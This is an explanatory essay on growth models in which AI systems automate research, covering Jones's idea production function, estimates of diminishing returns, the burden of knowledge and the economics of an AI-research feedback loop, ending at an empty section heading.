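# Automated Researchers and Diminishing Returns to Ideas in Models of AI-Driven Growth

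## Why does research get harder, and where could AI help?

Economists who ask what artificial intelligence could do to economic growth often start from research, because better technology comes from people looking for ideas. If AI systems can look for ideas too, the world can enlarge its research workforce by building more computers. Davidson (2021) examined this possibility for the funder Open Philanthropy in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments at the research group Epoch AI in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They ask whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times today's pace. But each further percentage gain in technology has taken more research than the one before, which would work against the gains from extra researchers.

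Ideas matter for growth because they are nonrival, meaning that many people can use the same one at once. Every factory in the world can use the same machine design, though each needs its own machine. A country can therefore double its output by building and staffing a second copy of every factory, without reinventing the designs. If it also improves the designs, output more than doubles. Economists usually measure the level of technology, A, as total factor productivity, which is output per unit of combined inputs such as labour and machines.

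### The idea production function

The equation that turns research into technological progress goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. In the notation used here it reads:

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, the effective number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ determines how much growth increases when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number multiplies growth by only about 1.4, because some researchers duplicate others' work.

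The exponent β determines how much harder research gets as technology advances. When β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing by the same percentage every year, as in Paul Romer's 1990 model. When β is 1, they add the same absolute amount each year, so the percentage growth rate falls as the total rises. When β is above 1, the absolute additions also shrink.

Steady growth requires the right-hand side of the equation to stay constant, so S^λ must grow as fast as A^β. This means that λ times the growth rate of S equals β times the growth rate of A. The ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research and write as r, is therefore the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is also the percentage by which technology eventually rises after a permanent 1% increase in research effort. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu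 and Ho (2024) call estimating r by dividing these growth rates the "naive" method, suitable for rough estimates.

The sources use φ in two opposite senses. Davidson's φ equals 1 − β, while Erdil and Besiroglu write φ for β itself, so a β of 3.1 is a φ of −2.1 in Davidson's notation and 3.1 in theirs.

### How fast research gets harder

The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which divides the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it and checks whether the result stays constant over time. The paper calculates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gives the number of people the money could have hired.

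In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimate that research effort in the American economy as a whole had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while productivity growth per researcher had fallen by a factor of 41. Growth per researcher is productivity growth divided by research effort, so the rise in effort accounts for most of the fall. The remaining factor, a little under 2, is the slowdown in productivity growth.

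Computer chips show the same pattern. Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, held for nearly half a century, but keeping it going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's average contribution to growth in crop yields fell by about 5% a year, and research on cancer and heart disease showed a similar decline.

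Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32 for the American economy, based on the 2020 article. Setting λ to 1 gives a β of 1/0.32, or about 3.1.

If technology doubles, A^(−β) falls to 2^(−3.1) of its previous value, so each researcher contributes less than an eighth as much to the growth rate as before. Keeping the growth rate constant then requires 2^3.1, or about 8.6, times the research effort. If effort grows by 4.3% a year, technology grows by about 1.4% a year and takes about fifty years to double. The choice of λ hardly matters, because the required multiple of research effort depends only on the ratio of β to λ. With λ at 0.5, the same r gives a β of about 1.6 and the same multiple.

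Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews the evidence and finds a strong tendency for research to get harder, with some real exceptions. Cotton and wheat yields, for example, kept growing for long periods on roughly constant research. Research productivity has fallen at a similar rate in German and American firms and faster in Chinese firms, while the results for Japanese industries are mixed. One objection is that crop scientists now work on much besides yield, such as resistance to pests and drought, so yields understate what they achieve. Clancy agrees but doubts that the effect is large. For corn, the share of research aimed at yield would have to have fallen by 83 to 95% to explain the whole decline in research productivity.

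Another objection is that nobody should have expected a constant percentage. If a fixed team of cooks invents one recipe a year, the cookbook grows by 10% when it holds ten recipes and by 1% when it holds a hundred, though inventing a recipe has become no harder. In the equation this is the case β = 1. The estimate of 3.1 lies well above it, so on these numbers the absolute gain per researcher has fallen too, by a factor of about four for each doubling of technology. (With a λ of 0.5 the excess over 1 is much smaller, so this reply leans on λ in a way that the 8.6 does not.)

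A more serious challenge is that β may measure more than the difficulty of finding ideas. The Economic Innovation Group's essay *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* reports work by Teresa Fort and co-authors on four decades of data from American firms. They find that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as they used to, and turn those ideas into growth about as well. Growth has instead been slowed by something common to all firms, which the essay suggests might be the slower spread of ideas, an ageing population or regulation. If that is right, part of the 3.1 has nothing to do with finding ideas, and automated researchers would still face some of the difficulty when their ideas have to spread.

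Measurement problems also mean that the 3.1 estimate should have wide error bars. Erdil and colleagues note that productivity must be inferred from a model because it is never observed directly, and that in many fields no available measure of research effort predicts progress better than assuming effort has no effect.

### Three reasons for the difficulty

One explanation, which economists call "fishing out", is that people find the easy ideas first, so the remaining ones take more effort. This raises β, and it would affect human and machine researchers alike if they faced the same remaining ideas.

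Duplication, by contrast, depends on how many people are searching at once, regardless of the state of knowledge, so λ captures it. Because the number of researchers has grown so much, duplication also shows up in the data as falling output per researcher. A 2020 meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves, which Erdil and colleagues cite, found fairly strong diminishing returns of this sort.

Research also gets harder because of the burden of knowledge, which the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the equation) described in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (working paper, Jones 2005; published article, Jones 2009). Although ideas are nonrival, each person has to learn them from the beginning. A child can inherit a factory or a library, but not an understanding of physics. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it reaches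 the frontier. People can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or they can learn a narrower field, which leaves them less able to carry out an idea alone.

In Jones's model, knowledge lies around a circle. A would-be inventor picks a spot on the circle and decides how wide a stretch to master. Mastering a given stretch costs more as knowledge there gets deeper. Ideas then arrive at random, and each requires expertise over some stretch of its own. If that is wider than what the inventor knows, the inventor has to find partners. On a path of steady growth the model gives:

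growth rate of technology = (1 − σ) / (1 − χ + κ(δ − 1/ε)) × growth rate of population

The numerator, 1 − σ, is λ, where σ is the strength of duplication. The denominator is β, which has separate terms for the other two reasons. Fishing out makes χ negative and so raises β. The burden of knowledge is the last term. In it, δ is how fast knowledge deepens as technology advances, ε is how steeply the cost of learning rises with the amount learned, and κ (which replaces a letter of Jones's that would clash with β) is how much an inventor gains from breadth. Expertise narrows, and the term is positive, only when δ exceeds 1/ε, that is, when knowledge deepens faster than inventors' growing spending on education can keep up with.

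### Evidence for the burden

Jones tested the model on 2.9 million American patents granted between 1963 and 1999, and looked up the birth dates of some 56,000 inventors on a public website. Three trends stand out:

- The age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade.
- The average team grew from 1.70 inventors in 1975 to 2.25 at the end of the period. Among American inventors team size rose by 17% per decade.
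- Inventors working alone became less likely to switch fields between one patent and the next, which Jones reads as a 6% rise in specialisation per decade.

The rising age proves little by itself. In the model, education pays better as incomes grow, so people study longer whether or not the knowledge frontier has moved further away. The combination of longer study and narrower expertise still needs explaining.

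The comparison between fields is harder to explain away, because the model makes an odd prediction about it. Fields with deeper knowledge should have larger teams but not older beginners, since people enter the easier fields until the rewards even out. The data fit this prediction. Inventors obtained their first patent at an average age of about 29 in 30 of 36 technical categories, while teams averaged 2.90 people for drugs and 1.41 for amusement devices.

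The age data are limited because they cover only 7.5% of American inventors, mostly people who had not signed their patent rights over to an employer. The size of the effect on output is even less certain. Patents per American research worker fell by about half from 1975, which Jones calls roughly consistent with the growth of teams. But a rise from 1.70 to 2.25 inventors per patent would by itself cut patents per inventor by only about a quarter. Jones also concedes that output figures alone cannot separate the burden of knowledge from fishing out, since either would make researchers less productive.

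Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about the economics of science, disputes the premise that knowledge simply accumulates. Medieval astronomers spent lifetimes mastering Ptolemy's complicated system of circles upon circles around the Earth, but their successors could skip most of it once Copernicus had put the Sun at the centre. Tools also reduce how much people need to learn. A programmer, for example, can buy a laptop without learning how its chips are made. Tabarrok suspects that researchers are getting older and teams are growing because academic institutions have decayed, with cautious funders favouring established people and safe, labour-intensive projects.

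The point about Copernicus is sound, and Jones's model allows for it. δ can be negative, and the paper names scientific revolutions as one way the burden might fall. But examples of a lighter burden do not show that it got lighter in the late twentieth century, when inventors were becoming more specialized. Academic decay is also a poor explanation for the trends in patents, because companies own most of them. Jones found larger teams and older first-time inventors in companies and government too. Tabarrok has a stronger case for doubting that the burden explains much of the total decline, because nobody has measured its share.

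### More researchers, or easier research

AI can enter the equation in two places. One is S, research effort, which rises when a laboratory runs a thousand copies of a system that does a researcher's work. A tool that doubles every scientist's output also raises S, since it has the same effect as doubling the number of scientists. With λ at 1, ten times the research effort makes technology grow ten times as fast at first. If effort then stays at the new level, growth slows, returning to its old rate once technology has roughly doubled.

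AI can also lower β, so that each advance adds less to the difficulty of the next. If β fell from 3.1 to half that, doubling technology would require about 2.9 times the research effort to keep growth steady, instead of 8.6. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, model a similar effect. Each researcher can reach only part of what the world knows, and that share shrinks as the total grows, which is their version of the burden of knowledge. If reach grows as the square root of the total, a fourfold increase in knowledge doubles what one person can draw on but halves the share. AI that finds relevant papers or picks promising molecules out of millions slows the decline in that share and helps researchers search the combinations within their reach.

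How far β could fall depends on why research gets harder. Better access to knowledge could help where the difficulty comes from the limits of human learning, but not where earlier researchers have already found the easy ideas. Davidson includes AI in S and uses a value of β estimated from past human research, as do Erdil and Besiroglu.

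## How can automated researchers outrun diminishing returns?

A single batch of AI researchers is a one-off rise in research effort, so it would speed up growth only for a time. For growth to keep speeding up, research effort has to grow faster and faster. The models allow this because better technology raises output, and the extra output can fund more AI researchers.

### The loop that broke around 1880

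Davidson points out that for most of the past ten thousand years, better ideas produced more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. Growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so the second tenfold rise took far less time than the first.

From about 1880, people in the richest countries had fewer children as they grew richer. New ideas still raised output, but the gains went into higher incomes and better education instead of a larger population. Labour was no longer an accumulable input, one that grows when people invest more output in it. Income per head in the leading economies has since grown steadily at about 2% a year.

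AI could restore the feedback loop between ideas and output. Davidson imagines a company announcing robots that can do any task a human labourer can, at lower cost. Total labour is then human labour plus AI labour, and investors can add to it. More ideas lead to more output, more output to more AI workers, and more AI workers to more ideas. Without such AI, the same theory predicts that growth will slow this century because population growth is slowing.

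The historical evidence is suggestive at best. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BCE and found that their technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their starting populations. But the sample is small, and Eurasia may also have begun with better plants and animals to domesticate. Figures for world output before 1500 are too poor to rule out roughly flat growth from 5000 BCE to 1600.

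Growth may instead have stopped accelerating because ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. Davidson checked this explanation against several growth models and found that growth would have kept accelerating in them if population had kept responding to output, even with returns to research as poor as those observed. This result depends on the models being accurate. But the argument that AI could accelerate growth does not depend on the ancient data, because it also follows from models that economists built to explain twentieth-century growth.

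### The condition for acceleration

Erdil and Besiroglu put the argument into two equations. One is the idea production function, with research effort bought out of output. The other describes production:

output = A × K^α

K stands for everything that investment can increase, including AI workers. The exponent α determines how much output rises when K grows and technology stays the same: doubling K multiplies output by 2^α. Growth accelerates if

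r + α > 1

so with r at 0.32, α has to exceed 0.68.

Suppose capital and research effort both double and technology has time to respond. Technology rises by a factor of 2^0.32, or 1.25, and the extra capital multiplies output by a further 2^α. If output more than doubles, investment has grown proportionally more than the capital stock, so the next doubling of capital takes less time.

| α | Output is multiplied by | The next doubling of capital takes |
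|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 20% less time |
| 0.68 | 2.0 | the same time |
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 6% more time |

In the first row, each doubling takes four-fifths as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take only five times as long as the first. If the model were literally true, output would become infinite on a particular date. Davidson answers that every model holds only within limits, and that this one could describe a long stretch of growth before physical constraints become binding.

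The condition also explains why growth is steady today. Erdil and Besiroglu give labour an exponent of 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for machines. As long as nobody can buy more human workers, α is only 0.3, and adding 0.32 gives 0.62, well below 1. If AI can replace workers, labour's 0.7 is added to the exponent on K, and α rises to about 1.

Growth could be lower if land or energy ran short. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the world could use about a thousand times as much energy as it does now and build on nearly a hundred times as much land. At 30% growth a year, output takes about 18 years to rise a hundredfold, so these limits would allow explosive growth for a time, but not permanently.

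The estimate of 0.32 may not hold for automated research. It comes from decades in which research effort grew by about 4% a year, and returns could shrink towards zero if billions of AI researchers went to work at once. The threshold for α would then rise towards 1. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that returns may fall. But an r of 0.32 already allows for ideas getting harder to find, and r would have to fall far below that to bring the threshold close to 1. If r fell to 0.1, each doubling of technology would take about a thousand times the research effort instead of 8.6 times, and α would still only have to exceed 0.9.

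Two other objections, that accelerating growth is a fragile result and that an unlimited supply of workers would drive down what each one adds, are weaker. In models that leave out research, the acceleration disappears if α slips just below 1, but with r at 0.32, α can fall by almost a third before the acceleration stops. Steady growth is the fragile case, because it requires r + α to equal exactly 1. More workers would each add less if the number of machines stayed fixed, but K includes the machines, which multiply along with the workers.

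### Cheap workers without new technology

Erdil and Besiroglu also make an argument that needs no technological progress at all. If AI workers and machines both double while technology stands still, output doubles. Growth is then steady instead of accelerating, but it can be very fast if AI workers are cheap. In their model it exceeds 30% a year when

cost of one AI worker < $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They put the cost at about $15,000, based on 2023 hardware prices and a rough estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. The economy then has to invest about 20% of its output, which is normal for a Western country.

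This result is sensitive to the guess about how many operations a second the brain performs. At 10^16, which is at the high end of the estimates used, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would make up that difference in a little over eight years. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies, and an industrial welding robot costs about $100,000.

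Doubling the human population could double output by giving twice as many people the same goods, but AI workers would have to double it by raising consumption per person. Without new technology, that mostly means bringing everyone closer to how the richest already live. Erdil and Besiroglu think this leaves a lot of room for growth, but they concede that explosive growth would be much harder to reach if AI could not speed up research.

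### If AI automates only research

The loop is much weaker when AI does all the research but people still make the goods. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed this case, which Davidson discusses as an objection. Extra capital then adds nothing directly to production, so α is 0 and the condition becomes r > 1. Their model sets λ to 1, so β has to be below 1.

The estimate of β for the United States is 3.1. If technology doubles, output doubles and can pay for twice as many automated researchers. But keeping growth steady would take 8.6 times as many, so growth drops to less than a quarter of its previous rate. On these numbers, even fully automating research is not enough for explosive growth.

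Davidson replies that growth would still rise for a time while AI was taking over research, because research effort would be climbing quickly, and that returns to research might also improve. Davidson is most convinced by the reply that working out how to automate a job is itself research, so automated researchers could go on to automate the production of goods, which would bring α back towards 1. This is a reasonable expectation, but it assumes that more research will make it possible to automate the remaining jobs.

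Another reply is that returns diminish much more slowly in some fields than in the economy as a whole. Davidson cites estimates that put β at 0.2 for computer hardware and 0.15 for machine-learning software. At 0.2, each doubling of hardware performance takes only about 15% more research effort. This fits Moore's Law, in which an 18-fold increase in researchers sustained some twenty doublings. If returns stay this good in the fields that determine how many AI workers a given sum can buy, the number of AI workers could grow explosively and speed up research everywhere else.

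### The loop inside AI research

Recent work concentrates on software, where the loop could turn fastest because a company can put an improved system to work almost immediately. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, model the case in which AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of computers. A now stands for the quality of AI software instead of the technology of the whole economy. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is proportional to A. Putting A in place of S in the idea production function gives:

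growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is greater than β, which again means r > 1. Converting A into research effort is simple when software becomes cheaper to run, but less certain when it becomes more capable, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth.

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which covers three areas of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold. But the 90% intervals are wide, and in two areas they extend below 1, in one case to 0.38. The estimates may be too high because computing power grew rapidly over the same years and may have produced some of the gains credited to software. They may also be too low because they mostly ignore improvements that developers make after a model's initial training.

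Averaging the three areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months for software efficiency. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as today. A λ above 1 is odd because it means that researchers working at the same time help one another more than they duplicate work. With the same r but a λ of 1, β would be about 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. Progress still accelerates, but the timing depends on λ, which the data barely constrain.

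The time it takes to build each new system would limit the loop long before progress reached infinity. In the 17-month calculation, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, while a large training run can now last three months or more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this delay the generation time and shows that progress can reach infinity on a finite date only if the delay shrinks towards zero, however large the improvement in each generation. This counts against curves that reach infinity, but growth can still be faster than exponential with a fixed generation time. Developers can also improve a system several times between large training runs, which would make the delay less of an obstacle.

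AI does not yet do all the research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop can already sustain itself at this stage. They multiply three quantities:

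- the return to research, r
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- the amount by which AI becomes more capable when software efficiency improves

The product has to exceed 1. A lower estimate of r is about 1, because software efficiency and the inputs to AI research both seem to have tripled each year. At that value, even fully automated AI research would be right on the threshold.

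For today's partial automation, Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability in points on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The loop sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out at 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is too high, so the true gain per point is probably further below the threshold. But they expect that gain to rise, because recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did.

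### From better software to a larger economy

Software can progress faster without making the economy grow faster. AI might become very good at improving its own code, where it can test each change quickly, but remain much less useful in the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two loops in one model. In its network of research fields, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, as when better chips help people who write software. Higher output also funds more research in every field. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

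Cunningham and colleagues give the exact condition for growth to accelerate. They list everything that can accumulate, such as software, data and computers. For each pair, they take the percentage by which additions to one rise when the stock of the other is 1% larger, and they arrange these percentages in a square matrix. The condition is that the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a single number that measures the combined strength of the feedback loops, is above 1. If the list contains only technology and capital, this reduces to r + α > 1.

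Loops in the network that are too weak to accelerate progress alone can do so together. In a simplified version of the condition, their strengths add up, and progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade on its own. If AI companies' earnings buy enough extra chips and data to add 0.4, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates.

In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues combine full automation of software research with 5% automation in other fields, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The six-year figure is only as reliable as those trends, but the simulation weakens the objection that automating research alone achieves little. A small amount of automation elsewhere can be enough to produce infinite growth if returns in software are good.

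### How likely the authors think it is

Davidson's 2021 report gives two probabilities for explosive growth by 2100. In the conclusion, Davidson puts it above 10%, multiplying a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth follows if it does. Elsewhere in the report, the estimate is about 30%. The two are compatible because the first is only a lower bound. Neither assumes that advanced AI arrives, but Erdil and Besiroglu describe the 30% as Davidson's estimate conditional on its arrival.

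They estimate that if AI automates nearly all work this century, explosive growth is "about as likely as not", which means 33% to 66% on their scale. They call any estimate under 20% unreasonably low. In their introduction, they make the stronger claim that widespread automation and explosive growth have about even odds of both happening by 2100. Both statements can hold only if the chance of automation is at least three in four.

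Economists have been far more cautious. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, every expert was at least 90% sure that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But the survey showed them growth rates only for the twentieth century, and it did not mention AI or ask about explosive growth.

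## Would modelling the burden of knowledge change the results?

If part of the measured β reflects how much people have to learn, that part may not apply to automated researchers. Growth models that use the β measured for human researchers would then understate what automated researchers can do.

### How the growth models treat the burden

Davidson explains the exponent β by fishing out and an opposing effect, "standing on shoulders", which makes research easier because researchers can use earlier inventions such as the internet. The explanation does not include longer training or narrower expertise, and a list of open questions in Davidson calls the exponent the "fishing out" parameter. Davidson does point out that human minds and lifespans are finite, when criticising a different theory in which people grow richer by adding to their skills without limit. These limits would also make research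 harder as knowledge accumulates, which is the burden of knowledge, but Davidson does not use them to explain β.

Davidson considers that AI might change how people discover ideas, but finds this "more speculative" than AI replacing workers. In two notes, Davidson cites the model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl and mentions that AI assistance could make the returns to research diminish less steeply. In the section that sets out their own model, Erdil and Besiroglu represent the difficulty of finding ideas as a single exponent, taken from Bloom and colleagues, and do not separate the causes of that difficulty.

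Benjamin Jones, the economist who proposed the burden of knowledge, leaves it out of his own model of automated research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), he writes that AI's ability to bring together wide-ranging knowledge may be "an essential advantage". His example is GNoME, an AI system that looks for new materials among combinations that people would struggle to see. But in his equations AI only adds to research effort, and the exponent that makes research harder over time is the same whether people or AI do the work.

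### Is one exponent enough?

A good reason to leave out the burden of knowledge is that adding it separately would count it twice. Bloom and colleagues compared growth with research effort over many decades, so their estimate of 3.1 already includes whatever made research harder in those years. A forecaster who expects people to go on doing research in the same way needs only the total effect, not its causes.

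The causes of diminishing returns start to matter when AI systems do the research instead of people. Agrawal and colleagues cite an estimate that the scientific literature grows by 8 or 9% a year, which doubles it every eight or nine years. Every new human researcher has to learn their field from the beginning. Developers also have to train their systems on more material as the literature grows, but they pay for the training once and can then run thousands of copies that all start with what the first one learned.

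So the single exponent summarizes past research well, but it may not be a reliable guide to automated research, where it probably underestimates growth. Some of the burden of knowledge would remain, however, wherever people still have to understand the work to direct or check it.

### What a lower β would do

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the burden accounts for 1.1 of the 3.1 and that automated researchers are free of it. β then falls to 2. With λ at 1, the numbers change as follows:

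| β | r | Research effort needed to keep growth steady when technology doubles | Growth accelerates if α exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.32 | 8.6 times as much | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 times as much | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 times as much | 0 |

If AI can do nearly all work, α is close to 1 and growth accelerates with any of these values. A lower β makes it accelerate more. With α at 1, each doubling of capital would take 29% less time than the one before, instead of 20% less.

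The difference matters more in a partly automated economy. Suppose AI does all the research and also takes over a share of other work, so that α rises from 0.3, the exponent for machines alone, towards 1 in proportion to that share. With β at 3.1, AI would have to do about 54% of the other work before growth accelerated. With β at 2, about 29% would be enough. (This assumes that plenty of automated work can make up for a shortage of the rest, which bottlenecks would prevent.)

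Nobody knows whether 1.1 is the right amount to subtract, but Jones's patent data allow a rough check. Teams of American inventors grew by 17% per decade, while research effort grew by 4.3% a year, or 52% per decade. On a logarithmic scale, the growth in teams was 37% of the growth in research effort. If the growth in teams captured the whole burden, the burden would account for about 37% of β, close to the 35% in the illustration. That assumption is doubtful. Teams may also have grown because communication became cheaper, and narrow expertise may reduce research productivity by more than the growth in teams shows.

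Even a burden of that size would not let research automation alone accelerate growth. In the model where people still make all the goods, r has to exceed 1, so β has to fall from 3.1 to below 1, and the burden would have to account for more than two thirds of β. This fraction is the same for any λ, because r always has to rise from 0.32 to above 1. If the model also includes ordinary machines, with their exponent of 0.3, r only has to exceed 0.7, but the burden would still have to account for more than half of β.

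Automated researchers would also regain the productivity already lost to the burden. Research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, which, with r at 0.32, implies that technology has risen about 2.7-fold. If 1.1 of β came from the burden throughout, the burden has cut each researcher's contribution by a factor of 2.7^1.1, or about 3. An AI researcher free of it would then do the work of about three otherwise equally able people. This is a one-off gain in S, separate from the lasting effect of a lower β.

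Duplication could cancel much of this, because copies of one system all know the same things and may pursue the same ideas. If λ fell from 1 to 0.64 while β fell to 2, r would be back at 0.32. The evidence on whether AI narrows research is mixed. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites two studies. In the first, Hao and co-authors examined papers from 1980 to 2025 and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics shrank by nearly 5%. In the second, Hill and Stein found that after the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, basic research increased on proteins whose structure had been unknown, compared with those already mapped.

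### Models in which AI widens what people can know

Agrawal and colleagues build the burden of knowledge into the idea production function. If A is the world's stock of knowledge, one researcher can reach A^ρ of it, where ρ is between 0 and 1 (the paper writes this exponent as φ). New ideas come from combining the pieces within reach. Ten pieces allow about a thousand combinations and twenty allow about a million, so a small increase in reach adds many more combinations. This also explains why researchers form teams. Two researchers who know ten pieces each, with no overlap, have about two thousand combinations if they work apart, but about a million if they pool what they know.

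Most combinations are worthless or already known. A separate parameter therefore determines how far discoveries increase with the number of combinations, and it covers fishing out. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the flood of combinations eventually overwhelms any search technology, so that this parameter shrinks towards zero. In the long run the equation becomes:

growth rate of A ∝ S^λ × A^(−(1 − ρ))

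β is then 1 − ρ. An AI system that finds relevant papers raises ρ and lowers β for good. If ρ rose from 0.5 to 0.6, β would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, and the same growth in the number of researchers would sustain growth a quarter faster. An AI system that picks promising drug molecules, by contrast, raises the search parameter and speeds up growth only for a time. If the search parameter never quite faded to zero, growth would eventually rise without limit, which Agrawal and colleagues describe as another route to an economic singularity.

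The model usefully separates the two effects, but it fits the measured figures badly. Its β is always below 1, whereas the estimate with λ at 1 is 3.1. To match an r of 0.32, λ would have to be below 0.32, which means very heavy duplication. All of the long-run difficulty in the model also comes from limited reach, which is as extreme an assumption as attributing all of it to fishing out.

### How more AI could make research worse

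Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, leave the inventing to people and give AI the job of digesting what is already known. Researchers work from a condensed version of it:

condensed knowledge = stock of knowledge / level of AI

As the amount of condensed knowledge increases, each researcher's productivity rises at first because there are more ideas to build on. Past a peak, it falls because researchers cannot cope with so much knowledge, which is the burden.

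In steady growth the condensed amount stays constant, so the stock of knowledge has to grow as fast as AI improves. Faster AI progress therefore always means faster long-run growth, but it can make each researcher less productive. In a range just below the peak, which Mi and colleagues call the "AI trap", people would benefit from knowing more, but faster AI progress filters out more of what they could have used. Their example is a groove pattern that engineers designed for space shuttle runways and others later used to make highways safer. A specialised AI tool might have discarded it as irrelevant to roads. Growth still rises in the trap because a larger share of the workforce moves into research.

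Above the peak, where researchers are overloaded, the same filtering makes them more productive. Mi and colleagues do not estimate which side of the peak real scientists are on. They also assume that AI cannot come up with fundamentally new ideas, so the trap applies to AI that assists researchers, not to the automated researchers in Davidson's or Erdil and Besiroglu's models.

In the model by Bazzichi and colleagues, competition can discourage ambitious research as automation increases. A firm tries to combine ideas and chooses how far apart they are. Combinations of distant ideas succeed less often but bring larger advances. A firm that succeeds has a monopoly until the next innovation displaces it. AI makes distant combinations relatively easier, which encourages ambitious projects. But AI also helps rivals, and a distant combination opens up more opportunities for them, so an ambitious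 firm may lose its monopoly sooner. Past a certain level of automation, firms turn to smaller and safer improvements.

In the main simulation, firms become more ambitious until AI does about 80% of research tasks, and less ambitious after that. Growth keeps rising throughout because the smaller innovations arrive more often. In another simulation, distant innovations bring larger gains but give rivals more opportunities, and extra researchers interfere with one another less. Ambition then peaks at about 25% automation and growth at about 70%. These percentages depend on illustrative parameter values. If distant innovations gave rivals no more opportunities than nearby ones, more automation would never make firms less ambitious in this model. Any slowdown in growth therefore comes from how firms earn their profits, and longer patent protection could counteract it.

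Competition may account for part of the measured β. Mi and colleagues cite Ando, Bessen and Wang, who found that research in American manufacturing has become better at producing useful ideas. They attribute slower productivity growth to competition between firms and to technology becoming obsolete faster. If they are right, removing the burden of knowledge would not reduce that part of β, and AI that helped every firm innovate could make it worse.

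### Telling the burden from fishing out

Economists cannot separate the two causes using output figures, so they have to look for other evidence. The average numbers of authors and references per AI paper have grown since the 1980s, as the burden hypothesis predicts, but changing publication habits could also explain this.

The effects of AI on researchers would provide better tests. If the burden is large, people who use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge should find it easier to move between fields, which would reverse one of the trends that Jones found in patents. Fishing out gives no reason to expect this. Smaller teams would be weaker evidence of a large burden, because AI could also shrink a team by doing its routine work.

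The most direct test would be to estimate β for automated researchers. Experimenters could give one AI system the best methods in a field as they stood in successive years and record how much computing it needed for the next 10% improvement. If the requirement rose as steeply as human research effort had, limits on human learning could not be the main cause of the rise in human effort. If it rose more slowly, the gap would measure the burden. The system's training data would have to end before the first of those years, because newer data might include the later discoveries. Experimenters could also train one system on a single field and another on everything. If the broader system's lead grew as the field matured, that would be evidence of the burden.

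## How much do tasks that AI cannot do hold research back?

Growth accelerates in these models only if AI can replace nearly all workers, or if abundant automated work can make up for a shortage of human work. Critics expect bottlenecks, essential tasks that AI cannot speed up, to limit overall progress. Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI debated the question in the magazine *Asterisk* in June 2023.

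In *The Great Inflection*, Clancy and Besiroglu define explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's annual rate, sustained for at least a decade. Income per person grew by roughly 2% a year in the twentieth century, so this means about 20% a year, or a sixfold rise in ten years. If AI can do most or all of the tasks people do now, Besiroglu puts the chance of explosive growth at 65%. Clancy puts it at 10 to 20%, mostly at the slow end of explosive growth. Besiroglu closes by recommending a range of 25 to 75%, which starts above Clancy's highest figure.

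### Automation without acceleration

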